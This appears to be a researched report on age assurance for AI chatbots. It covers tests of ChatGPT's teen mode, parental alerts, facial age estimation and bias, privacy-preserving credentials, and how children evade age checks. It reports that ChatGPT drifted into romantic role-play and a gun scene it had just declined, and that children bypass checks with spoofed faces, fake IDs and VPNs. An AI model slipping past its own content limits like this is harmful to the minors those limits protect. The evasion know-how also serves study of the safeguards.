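The Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger age prediction in September 2026. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13.

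ChatGPT never moved these accounts into the teenage version, even though the model that writes its replies took the user's age into account and sometimes correctly repeated that the user was 13. A parent who saw such a reply could easily conclude that the protections were on.

This test covered only a few accounts over a week, so it can't provide an error rate. The system may need a longer history, or may not yet have applied to these accounts, and the Institute has asked OpenAI to clarify which accounts the system covers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to default to the safer version when information is incomplete, which would seem clearly to apply to a week-old account whose owner claims to be both 19 and 13.

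Going by the 12% figure, the system would catch 88% of minors, but it caught none of these. Both results could be accurate if it does well with teenagers who give their real age or have used ChatGPT for months, but badly with those who have just signed up as adults. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argues on the Institute's behalf that OpenAI must identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving users access.

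### Testing what teen mode does

The Institute also compared ChatGPT's behaviour towards known teenagers before and after the August launch. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half in July and early August and the rest from 25 August to 28 September. They used accounts registered to teenagers, so the results show how ChatGPT treats users whose age is already on record.

ChatGPT's filters for explicit content blocked every request for sexual or romantic role-play in both periods, but less obvious requests got through. ChatGPT would not respond romantically to "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were her partner. It also said it would not role-play a scene with a gun, then began narrating one in the next sentence.

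For mental health, the testers used 390 prompts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis hotline, a professional or another medical resource. On linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the results for those 201 prompts were:

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
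| Any of these resources | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Hotline referrals fell most for depression, from 63% to 3%, and less for suicide and self-harm, from 88% to 77%. The psychiatrists nevertheless judged much of the advice clinically sound, and some of it better than before. It's unclear how much of the change came from the teenage version. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two periods, and the testers didn't measure how consistently they scored the replies.

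The rules on emotional dependence made little visible difference. The Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies were functionally identical before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT replied in both periods that she didn't have to stop. The Institute also found no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated the 13-year-old and the 17-year-old, so it effectively handles under-18s as a single age group.

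The tools for schoolwork were easy to avoid. In 80 test runs with Study mode off, the homework reminder appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT completed the assignment every time. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. During Study Hours set by a parent, a teenager could delete the "@study" tag from her message and get the full answer.

### Alerts to parents

To test alerts to parents, the Institute's testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

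Alerts did arrive in the longer tests, but rarely. One account received two alerts over several weeks, while testers sent 541 prompts that the psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource. One came three hours after the first such prompt and the other three days after it. After the launch, a different account received two alerts within an hour of testing on these subjects. The Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single message is. A teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year and mentions suicide for the first time might therefore not trigger an alert.

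OpenAI objects that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time than that and some for longer, but none had produced an alert.

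The objection weakens the test of new accounts but does not invalidate it. It does not apply to the missing hotlines or the failure to detect teenagers who had signed up as adults. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, although the Institute says it has full editorial independence.

In November 2025, testers from the Family Online Safety Institute called ChatGPT's account protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content", according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. Age prediction has since made the protections less optional, at least for the teenagers it identifies.

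### What other companies do

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from its main feature, open-ended conversations with its characters, by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Minors kept some features, including image generation and access to their old chats. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that in the weeks before the ban, the company estimated users' ages from the kinds of character they chose to talk to and limited those it judged to be minors to two hours. Choice of character may be a useful clue to age, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have that information.

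According to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025), Character.AI's system is meant to predict a user's age from behaviour, restrict those who seem to be under 18 and send anyone who objects to Persona for a selfie. If the selfie is inconclusive, an ID check follows. PiunikaWeb reported that the checks were still limited to the United States that November, and that some adults mistaken for minors couldn't verify themselves with an ID. Character.AI told them to contact customer support.

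Mistakes matter more at Character.AI than at OpenAI, because an adult misclassified as a minor loses the conversations the product is built for. A minor misclassified as an adult keeps access to a product that the company has decided is unsuitable for minors. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, state attorneys general said 2.1 million of its more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors. Many of these accounts may date from before the ban, so the number doesn't show that the ban failed. It also presumably leaves out minors who passed as adults. The service will continue under a new owner, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

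Google was using a similar age-prediction system on YouTube before OpenAI introduced its own, according to Android Authority. Google also runs the Play Store and Family Link, so when a teenager first opens Gemini, its chatbot, the company may already have a birthdate that a parent entered. Meta could draw on a user's Instagram or Facebook history, if she has one. A company that offers only a chatbot has to start with what the user tells it and how she behaves there.

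Outside ratings of these products mostly concern how they treat teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute has rated Gemini a high risk, both the version with teen protections and the one for children under 13, and Meta AI an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's Claude received a moderate rating. In another assessment, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teen accounts and found that all four missed warning signs in conversations about mental health. Because the testers used teen accounts, the findings don't show which company would notice a 14-year-old who had signed up as an adult.

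### Where age prediction doesn't reach

OpenAI's age prediction works on accounts with a consumer plan, so it can't estimate the age of someone who chats without logging in. A provider could give every anonymous visitor the teenage version. Adults would then have to log in to get the full version, which is a much smaller burden than showing an ID.

Children are harder to identify in apps built on another company's model. The developer of a companion app can pay to send each message to a large company's model through an API. The model's owner receives the text but usually has no account for the person who wrote it. The app's developer knows when that person signed up and at what hours they talk, but may be a small firm with no age-prediction system. The 14-year-old could therefore be in the teenage version of ChatGPT but be an unknown user in an app that runs on a very similar model. The model's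 owner can make the model refuse some requests from everyone, or require developers to pass on an age signal. Otherwise the developer has to identify and protect children itself.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without a provider. If the girl runs one on a computer at home, there is no account to assess and no company server to filter the replies. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests before releasing it, but other people can retrain it to comply and share their version. The only remaining protection is the computer's own controls, which are weak.

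## What does an identity check prove?

A passport is very good evidence of a person's date of birth, but much poorer evidence of who is typing to a chatbot three weeks after someone uploaded it. Companies and regulators still treat identity checks as the firm evidence to fall back on when weaker methods fail. For example, an adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a teenager may be able to correct the mistake with a selfie or a government ID.

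### From the document to the person typing

Suppose the 14-year-old's friend, who is 19, photographs his driving licence to unlock the adult version of a chatbot. The company can conclude that an adult is using the account only if the licence is genuine, it belongs to the person who presented it, and that person does the typing afterwards. The photograph is evidence for the first. A live selfie, which software compares with the picture on the licence, adds evidence for the second. The check provides no evidence for the third, because the 14-year-old can pick up the phone a minute later.

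An identity check may not prove even that the document is genuine. Software given only a photograph has to judge from the image whether the card is real. Lueks and colleagues note that reading the chip in a modern ID gives a stronger guarantee. Someone may also present a genuine document that belongs to another person. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part C*, from an Australian government trial of age-checking products, found room for improvement in detecting lost or stolen documents in real time.

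Other methods rely on different records, or on none:

| Method | What the user does | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Document photo | Uploads a picture of an ID | The user has an image of an adult's document |
| Document plus selfie | Also shows a face to the camera | Someone who resembles the document's photo took part |
| Facial age estimation | Shows a face to the camera | The face looks older than the threshold |
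| Credit card | Makes a tiny payment | The user has the details of a card that normally belongs to an adult |
| Phone number | Enters a code from a text message | The user can read messages sent to a number that probably belongs to an adult |
| Email address | Clicks a link | The user controls an account old enough to suggest an adult owner |
| Bank login or national electronic identity | Logs in with an organisation that knows the user's age | Someone with an adult's login took part |
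| Digital wallet | Approves a request on a phone | Someone who can unlock the wallet has access to an adult's credential |

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026), a study of European pornography sites, describes another method. The user buys a ticket in a shop, where staff check an ID, and redeems it online. The user sends no document over the internet, but the website has to trust the shop and can't tell whether the person redeeming the ticket is the one who bought it.

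The card, mobile-operator and email checks are the most indirect. A teenager may know her mother's card number or have a phone on her father's contract. An email check might pass a 14-year-old whose parents opened an account for her when she was born. Ofcom nonetheless includes all three among the methods that can be "highly effective", as Rijo explains in *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026).

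These differences can disappear once the check is over. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children. They point out that a government ID and a birthdate typed into a box can both lead to the same claim, "over 18". A chatbot company that receives this claim doesn't know which kind of evidence supports it unless the sender adds a label, as Google does with its tiers.

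### What a face can show

Facial age estimation needs no document and uses the face of the person in front of the camera. Software finds the face and usually checks that it belongs to a living person. A neural network trained on photos of people of known age then estimates the person's age, and the operator compares the estimate with a threshold. Unlike face recognition, the method doesn't need to identify the person, so the operator can delete the photo straight away.

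The main independent tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency runs developers' algorithms on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. One measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and real age in either direction. In the report's August 2025 update, one of the best algorithms, Regula's, was off by an average of 2.0 to 2.6 years for people aged 18 to 24, depending on the set of photos. Yoti's latest version was off by an average of 2.4 to 4.3 years. OpenAI was using Yoti's checks in 2025, according to *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025).

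Yoti's own figures are better. Biometric Update reports that in July 2025 the company put its average error at 2.1 years for this age group and 1.1 years for 13- to 17-year-olds. Much of the difference may come from the photos, since Yoti did worst in NIST's tests on border pictures taken with a webcam. Those pictures are probably closer than office portraits to what a teenager's laptop produces. Yoti also says it correctly places 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds under 21, but that measure counts a 17-year-old estimated to be 20 as a success.

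How many minors get through depends on the threshold. For a limit of 18, operators usually choose 25, a policy called Challenge 25, and anyone who appears younger has to prove their age another way. This table shows how many people Hanaoka and colleagues found would pass on their face alone, using photos from immigration offices:

| Real age | Estimated at 25 or over by Regula | Estimated at 25 or over by Yoti |
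|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 24.2% |

With a buffer of seven years, Regula's and Yoti's face-scan algorithms stop nearly all 14-year-olds and most 17-year-olds. They also stop most young adults. Regula's would send 88% of 20-year-olds to a second check, and Yoti's would send 76%. A face scan with this buffer therefore seldom settles whether someone close to the age limit is old enough, and that person usually has to show a document or a card next.

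A larger buffer sends more adults to another check. When Hanaoka and colleagues raised the threshold for Yoti's algorithm from 25 to 31, the share of minors who passed fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the share of adults who needed another check rose from 9.2% to 21.6%. The calculation gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, so a chatbot with mostly young users would challenge a larger share of its adults.

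NIST has since tested newer algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate in the Challenge 25 test was 1.7% in May 2026, with a margin of one percentage point. A false positive here is a minor who passes as an adult. The best algorithm in the 2025 report passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds, but NIST calculates these rates for several age groups, so the two figures may not cover the same one. There is also no single best product to buy, because the rankings shift with the ages tested, the threshold, the demographic group and the image resolution, according to *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026).

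Age estimates can also vary for the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the first six algorithms they tested on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina had taken every day for years with the same technique. Even the most consistent algorithm's estimates had a standard deviation of more than two years.

### Sex, skin tone and younger teenagers

Most algorithms in the NIST report let through more girls than boys. Yoti's let 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 through Challenge 25, compared with 0.8% of boys. Regula's let through 1.2% of girls and 0.3% of boys. A company that relied on either algorithm would apply its protections for teenagers to a smaller share of girls than of boys.

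Pass rates also vary by region of birth. Yoti's algorithm passed about 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia and 11% of those born in East Africa, but 0.6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. An older algorithm from Neurotechnology passed 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa. Its successor passed 10% of that group, but 37% of boys the same age born in East Asia. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and doesn't measure skin tone, partly because many other facial features affect the estimate.

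The gaps are narrowing in the newest algorithms. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that an algorithm from the company ROC had average errors of 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 for West African men in February 2026, the lowest for those groups. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* traces the remaining bias to a shortage of representative photos for training and testing, especially of children. Ethical and legal obstacles make these photos hard to collect, so developers can't quickly fix the problem by adding more data.

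The Australian trial examined skin tone, but its findings are disputed. Its final report found "no significant evidence" of systematic differences in error rates between skin-tone groups. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and concluded that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or South-East Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Passages from the trial's own text partly support the critics. One, quoted by Biometric Update, describes more false positives among users with darker skin and those aged 16 to 20. Another, quoted in Geo News' *Australian report questions reliability of age checks before teen social media ban*, says some systems were less accurate for non-Caucasian and female-presenting people near the age limit. Together, these findings suggest that the average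 product may treat groups similarly while some products don't. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* also says its analysis isn't deep enough to clear all 48 participants on safeguards such as privacy and security.

Age limits below 18 are even harder to apply. With a minimum age of 13, systems in the trial wrongly rejected 22% of 13-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds. The pass rate exceeded 95% only for users aged 16 and over. The trial suggested admitting only people who appear to be at least 16, but that would turn away even more of the 13- to 15-year-olds whom the rules allow in.

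### Proving an age without revealing an identity

A digital credential can carry the strength of a document check to a website without carrying the document. Suppose the 19-year-old wants to prove to a chatbot company that he is an adult:

1. An issuer, such as his bank or a government agency, establishes his age once.
2. The issuer puts his birthdate in a digital credential and signs it. Only the issuer can produce the signature, because that takes a secret key, but anyone can check it with a matching public key. If he altered the birthdate, the signature would no longer fit. His phone stores the credential in a wallet app.
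3. When he opens the chatbot, the company's server asks for proof that he is over 18. The wallet generates a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a credential with a valid signature from this issuer, and that the birthdate in it is at least 18 years ago.
4. The server checks the proof with the issuer's public key and unlocks the adult version.

The wallet proves that it holds a birthdate *b* and a signature *s* such that Verify(public key, *b*, *s*) = true and *b* ≤ today − 18 years. The server receives neither *b* nor *s*.

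Someone can prove they have a signature without showing it. In the simplest such proofs, the server sends a random challenge, and a wallet without a valid credential could prepare a correct answer to at most half of the possible challenges. After 40 rounds, such a wallet would have less than one chance in a trillion of having answered every challenge correctly. A wallet with a valid credential mixes fresh random numbers into every answer, so the answers don't reveal its secrets. Practical systems can compress the exchange into a single message.

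Lueks and colleagues list three properties that a private credential needs. The user can reveal one fact and withhold the rest, the issuer can't find out where he uses the credential, and the services can't recognise him from one proof to the next. Some designs provide only part of this:

| Design | What the issuer or age checker learns | What the chatbot company learns from the result |
|---|---|---|
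| Live check by an outside company | The user's document or face, and usually which service he wants to use | That he is over 18 |
| Single-use tokens, issued in batches | His identity when it issues them, and where he used one if the service passes it back | That he is over 18, with no link between visits if he uses each token once |
| Zero-knowledge credential | His identity when it issues the credential | That he is over 18, with no link between visits |

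The last design provides double anonymity, meaning the age checker doesn't learn which site the user visits and the site doesn't learn who the user is. Lavermicocca and colleagues found that French and Italian rules for pornography sites require at least one double-anonymous option. Double anonymity is hard to achieve with a live check, because the age checker deals with users just as they are trying to enter the site.

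Double anonymity covers only the age check. If the friend pays for his chatbot subscription with a credit card, the company has his name anyway. The difference between the designs is much larger for someone who uses a chatbot without an account.

### Why someone else can use the proof

The server in this example has verified that a wallet contains an adult's credential, but not that the adult is holding the phone. The friend can approve the request and pass his phone to the girl, or approve it for an account that she then uses on her own. Lueks and colleagues stress that stronger cryptography helps very little here. Anyone old enough can do this for a child, and may need to do it only once if the phone or account stores the result. A live check at every visit would require the friend's help each time, but it would also reveal each visit to the age checker.

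Privacy protections make it harder to detect people lending their credentials. If services can't link one proof to another, they can't tell that a single credential has been used to open accounts for 30 teenagers.

Designers can tie the credential to a device by keeping a secret key in a part of the phone where nobody can copy it. The friend could then still lend his phone, but he couldn't send copies of his credential to classmates. Designers can also require a face match before each proof, which would stop the girl from using the phone alone. But as Lavermicocca and colleagues observe, such binding can make people identifiable again. A device key that every service sees works like a serial number, and a face match needs a stored record of someone's face. A good design keeps the face record on the phone and hides the device key inside the zero-knowledge proof, but this makes the proof more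 complicated, and the service has to rely on the phone to do the face match properly. Even this design doesn't help once the friend has unlocked the account and walked away.

### The EU app and Google Wallet

The European Union is building a digital identity wallet that lets people store official credentials and use them across Europe. According to Lueks and colleagues, the framework requires all three privacy properties. In June 2026, Lavermicocca and colleagues still described the wallet as forthcoming, and added that existing national electronic identities weren't designed to prove a user's age without revealing who the user is.

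In the meantime, the European Commission has developed a separate age-verification app for member states to adapt. The first version, released in July 2025, used single-use tokens issued in batches, with zero-knowledge proofs planned for later. Lueks and colleagues note that batch tokens in general have a weakness: an issuer can recognise a token if it sees it again. The user would have to trust the issuer and the website not to compare records, whereas a zero-knowledge credential would make the comparison useless.

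Google took a different approach in 2025, when it began building zero-knowledge proofs into Google Wallet. According to Lueks and colleagues, its method works directly from the data in a modern passport or ID card, which the issuing government has already signed, so no bank or agency has to create a new credential first. That could make it quicker to introduce in countries without a national wallet. Researchers have examined the cryptography of older credential systems such as Idemix and U-Prove for two decades, but Google's system is highly complex and relies on very recent advances. In March 2026, Lueks and colleagues wrote that the research community had yet to verify it. They don't report a flaw, but a mistake in the cryptography could let people forge proofs for any service that accepts them.

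### People without papers

Every credential starts with a check that some people can't pass. Many teenagers have no identity documents. Lueks and colleagues note that German law requires them only from the age of 16. A 14-year-old's parents could vouch for her, but the service would then have to establish that they are her parents, and official documents in many countries rarely record this.

Adults may also be unable to pass an identity check. A bank can't vouch for someone who has no account. Document checks typically accept only the types of ID listed for each country. A recent migrant may hold a valid passport that isn't on the list, and may not yet qualify for a national electronic identity. Wallets exclude people without a suitable phone.

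The industry's main reply is that facial estimation works without identity documents. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* found that age estimation can be done in Australia, and the trial's organisers recommend it as fast and document-free. This helps a 45-year-old migrant without documents, who will almost certainly look over 25. It does little for a 20-year-old without them, because under Challenge 25 Yoti's algorithm would send about three in four people of that age to a second check. The trial also reported that document-based verification performed broadly consistently across demographic groups, including Indigenous people, but that doesn't help anyone who lacks the document.

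A better reply is to offer several methods, as some regulators require, so that a person who fails one can try another. But each added method also gives a 14-year-old another chance to pass as an adult, and the overall protection can't be better than that of the easiest method to pass. Ma and colleagues found that research on age checks rarely identifies who is responsible when a child is unjustly excluded, or what the child can do about it.

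Some people who have identity documents are unwilling to show them. Lueks and colleagues cite a British poll in which only 37% of adults would be willing to prove their age to use social media, although large majorities supported age checks in principle. In an Australian study, about two-thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official ID, and 38% were comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print. People of all ages were most comfortable with tokens that confirm their age without revealing other details. This preference is encouraging for digital wallets, although few of those people are likely to have used one.

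### Old enough and still at risk

Even a perfect identity check, like any other age control, lets through adults who are at risk. Zero-knowledge proofs are designed to reveal only the user's age to the chatbot company.

Proving his age can reduce his protection. If OpenAI had placed him in the teenage version, proving that he is an adult would remove the restrictions on role-play and the extra rules about emotional dependence. He is entitled to make that choice as an adult, but his age doesn't show whether he still needs those protections.

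## How do users get round each kind of control?

Children rarely need technical skill to get past an age check. In British surveys, the most common method is giving a false birthdate, which can defeat both a phone's age signal and a chatbot's sign-up page. Identity checks are harder to get past, and children usually have to use an adult's proof of age or connect through a country without the check.

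### What the child needs

| Control | What gets a child past it | What may still stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Age signal from the phone | A false age at set-up, or an older person's device | The provider's own estimate of her age |
| App-store block | A browser, or an adult's store account | The provider's checks on its website |
| Provider's age prediction | A new account with an adult birthdate, or an older person's account | A later prediction, once the account has some history |
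| Identity check | An adult's document, login or help, or a connection through another country | A face match, or a check that the provider repeats |

A phone asks for an age once, at set-up, when a parent may be watching. A chatbot company asks whenever someone opens an account, so a 14-year-old can try again as often as she likes. Each new account also starts without the history that age prediction depends on. If OpenAI moved her into the teenage version after three months, she could open a second account and be treated as an adult again for a while. The company could try to recognise her phone, but it would then have to keep records that link a child's accounts. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of Character.AI's young users, reports that weak enforcement of the age limits made it easy to sign up with a false age.

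Users who want to appear to be in another country usually use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server there so that websites detect the server's location instead of theirs. This helps only if the provider's checks differ by country.

### What British children say they do

BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, covered 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026, ten months after the Online Safety Act's child-safety rules took effect. It found that 39% said they had got round an age check at least once, and another 14% had tried and failed. It also found that 37% had picked a website, app or game because it had no age check, although some of those services may not have needed one.

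Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026) reports a similar figure, 32%, from a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 in autumn 2025. It covers only the previous two months, so the two results don't show a trend. The children had used these methods:

| Method | Share of all children surveyed |
|---|---|
| False birthdate | 13% |
| Someone else's login | 9% |
| Someone else's device | 8% |
| VPN | 7% |
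| Someone else's ID | 6% |
| A random photo, to pass a face check | 3% |

The trade body AVPA argues in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that entering a false birthdate doesn't show that real age checks fail. This is a fair objection, because both surveys count a birthdate box as an age check. But borrowed logins and devices are nearly as common as false birthdates, and they can get a user past even a strong check if an adult has already passed it.

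The surveys also can't show how children would respond if strong checks were everywhere. BMG's figures imply that about 3% of all children had used a relative's ID to pass as older, compared with about 11% who had given a false birthdate. However, only 17% had ever come across a request for a government ID. More children might borrow an ID if more services asked for one. Neither survey gives a separate figure for chatbots.

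Workarounds spread easily among children. At least half of the children in BMG's survey who had got round a check had learned how from friends or others their age. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern among 15 Australians aged 12 to 16, interviewed in small groups after Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. The children learned how the checks worked by experimenting and told each other about the weak points. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the interviews suggest that a method one child finds can soon reach a whole class.

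Some children get past an age check without trying. A 12-year-old boy told Internet Matters that Roblox, a gaming platform, had estimated from his face that he was 15, so he was now chatting with older children. He had no reason to correct the mistake.

### When parents help

In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of parents said they had helped their child get round an age check, and another 9% said they had allowed it. In the BMG survey, only 4% of children said a parent had actively helped them. The true figure is uncertain because the answers came from parents in one survey and children in the other, and the surveys covered different ages. Parents may remember typing in a birthdate that the child has forgotten or never knew about.

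The parents who spoke to Internet Matters generally thought they were making a sensible exception. One mother helped her 13-year-old get into a game that she knew and was happy with. A 12-year-old girl said her mother had used her own ID to let her livestream on TikTok.

This is a problem for every control that relies on a parent, including the birthdate on a new phone and the app store's request for consent. Parents will also find it harder to make a sensible exception for a chatbot than for a game. The mother had a good idea of what her child would see in the game, but nobody can know in advance what a companion chatbot will say over several months of private conversation.

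### Testing the checks on pornography sites

Lavermicocca and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, tested how well age checks resist attempts to get round them. They took the 100 most visited pornography sites in each of four countries, removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, and opened each of the remaining 154 sites through a connection in each country. An age check appeared on 69 sites for visitors from the UK, 38 for France, 7 for Germany and 4 for Italy. A child in any of the four countries could therefore avoid the checks by choosing a different site.

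Fifteen outside companies supplied most of the checks, and ten of them offered age estimation from a selfie. The researchers tried to pass these ten with false images, including recorded videos, computer-generated faces and the face filters common on social media. They delivered the images in three ways and allowed up to three attempts with each combination:

| How the false image reached the check | Providers it got past, out of 10 |
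|---|---|
| On a second screen in front of the camera | 5 |
| Through a simulated phone on a computer | 9 |
| Through a real phone with altered software | 7 |

No provider resisted every attack. The first row is the most relevant to the 14-year-old, because the other two methods take more technical skill. Face filters got past nine providers in at least one of the three set-ups, but only four when the researchers used a second screen. However, someone with the skill to use the harder methods could package them and sell them to people without it.

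The researchers sent obviously fake driving licences to the eight companies that accepted identity documents, and four let them through. The two companies that also compared the document with a selfie both rejected the fakes. Only one company offered checks by text message, and it accepted a temporary phone number. The three that offered checks by email rejected disposable addresses, but also rejected the researchers' own addresses, so the method failed for real adults. Credit-card checks were the only working method that the researchers tested and couldn't beat, but they tried only an invented card number, not a card borrowed from a parent.

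One genuine check could also serve several people. Of 15 sites where the researchers could test a verified account, 13 let two devices on different networks use it at the same time. On 11 of 26 sites that didn't require an account, the browser kept a record of a successful check for 100 days to a year. A younger brother who used the same browser during that time wouldn't have to prove his age. The sites also did little about VPNs. Only one of the 154 appeared to block them, and two others checked every visitor's age regardless of country.

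The study shows that these checks can fail, but it doesn't measure how many children get past them. The testers were all adults with expertise in computer security. Some results may also be out of date, because 12 of the 37 companies the researchers contacted said they were fixing the problems or planned to.

It is unclear how far the findings apply to chatbots, though chatbot providers and pornography sites share some suppliers. Yoti, whose checks OpenAI was using in 2025, is among the 15 companies, but the study doesn't name the company behind each result. A chatbot provider could also do better than a pornography site by continuing to look, after the check, for signs that the user is a child.

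### Moving to a less careful chatbot

A teenager barred from one chatbot can switch to any other that talks in a similar way. She doesn't lose touch with friends by switching, as she would if she left a social network they still used. When Character.AI announced that it would bar minors from open-ended chat, the commentator Matt Navarra warned in BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* that young users might move to less safe alternatives.

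The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for other chatbots after the ban, and smaller developers trying to attract them. One small platform it examined, Seewa.AI, lets users upload photos, about a third of which are tagged "intimate". The law firm CMS describes the services set up for these teenagers as quick to build, cheap to run and generally far less safe. This evidence doesn't show how many teenagers switched to other chatbots or how many stopped using such chatbots altogether.

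Some users who are attached to a particular character try to take it with them to another platform. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that its developer shut down. Many of them tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. The paper also examines Reddit posts around 30 shutdowns and other changes to companion chatbots, and reports that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. Posts from whole communities can't show how any one teenager reacts, but they suggest that some users look for a replacement when they are most distressed.

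Filters, like bans, can lead users to look for another product. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, quotes a user who vented to Character.AI, found that its filter now blocked even comforting replies, and asked for a good alternative. An adult could react this way as easily as a child.

If the girl runs an open-weight model herself, there is no provider to get past, though she needs a suitable computer and some technical confidence, or a friend who has both. She may also use such a model without knowing it, since a small company can build its chatbot on one and leave out the protections that a larger provider would add. The reporting on teenagers who left Character.AI doesn't say how many turned to open-weight models.

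Whether a block reduces harm therefore depends on where the blocked users go. Suppose a provider shuts out 100 teenagers, each of whom faced one unit of risk. If 70 give up chatbots and 30 move to a chatbot three times as risky, the total risk falls only from 100 units to 90. If the new chatbot is four times as risky, the total rises to 120.

Safer defaults might do better than a block. If they halved the risk and only five teenagers left for the chatbot with three times the risk, the total risk would be 62.5. But if only ten teenagers moved after a block, the total would be lower, at 30. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

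### Do two leaky controls make a tight one?

A provider could combine a phone's age signal with its own classifier and protect anyone whom either one identifies as a minor. Suppose that, out of 1,000 minors, the device signal misses 300 (30%) and the classifier misses 120 (12%, the rate once reported for OpenAI's system). The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(device misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the device missed)

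The first number is 30%. The second depends on how far the two controls miss the same children:

| How the errors are related | Share of the device's 300 missed minors whom the classifier also misses | Minors missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 36 (3.6%) |
| Partly overlapping | 30% | 90 (9%) |
| Every minor the classifier misses is also one the device misses | 40% | 120 (12%) |

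If the errors are independent, adding the device signal cuts the number of missed minors by 70%, from 120 to 36. In the last row, adding it doesn't reduce the number.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. A girl who enters a false age on her phone will probably enter one on the chatbot's sign-up page too, and OpenAI's classifier takes the stated age into account. If she borrows a friend's phone and account, both controls rely on evidence about the friend. In BMG's survey, 56% of children who had used a VPN had got round an age check, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. The figure was 71% for children who had set up a VPN themselves. Some link is inevitable because a VPN is one way to get round a check, but the gap may also mean that the same children are good at several methods.

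Controls that rely on different evidence should be less likely to miss the same users. A classifier that gave more weight to what the girl writes about than to the birthdate she entered would have a better chance of catching her after she had lied to the phone. But nobody appears to have published data on how often different controls miss the same users of a chatbot. Research on errors is limited in general, and only 25 of the 85 publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed dealt with accuracy, error or fairness.

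The results also depend on what the provider does when the controls disagree. If it trusts a phone that reports "18 or over" and ignores the classifier, it will miss all 300 minors whom the device missed, far more than it would miss with the classifier alone. If it acts on either warning, it will miss fewer minors but restrict more adults. For example, if the device wrongly reports 1% of adults as minors, the classifier wrongly flags 5%, and the errors are independent, the combination would restrict about 6% of adults.

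### Is it enough to stop casual access?

Age checks that can be bypassed still seem to put some children off, which supports Winecoff and Cooper's argument that a control can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone. In the Internet Matters survey, about a third of children who met an age check chose not to complete it. Some couldn't be bothered, while others realised the content was meant for older people. In BMG's survey, 43% of children said they had never tried to get round a check.

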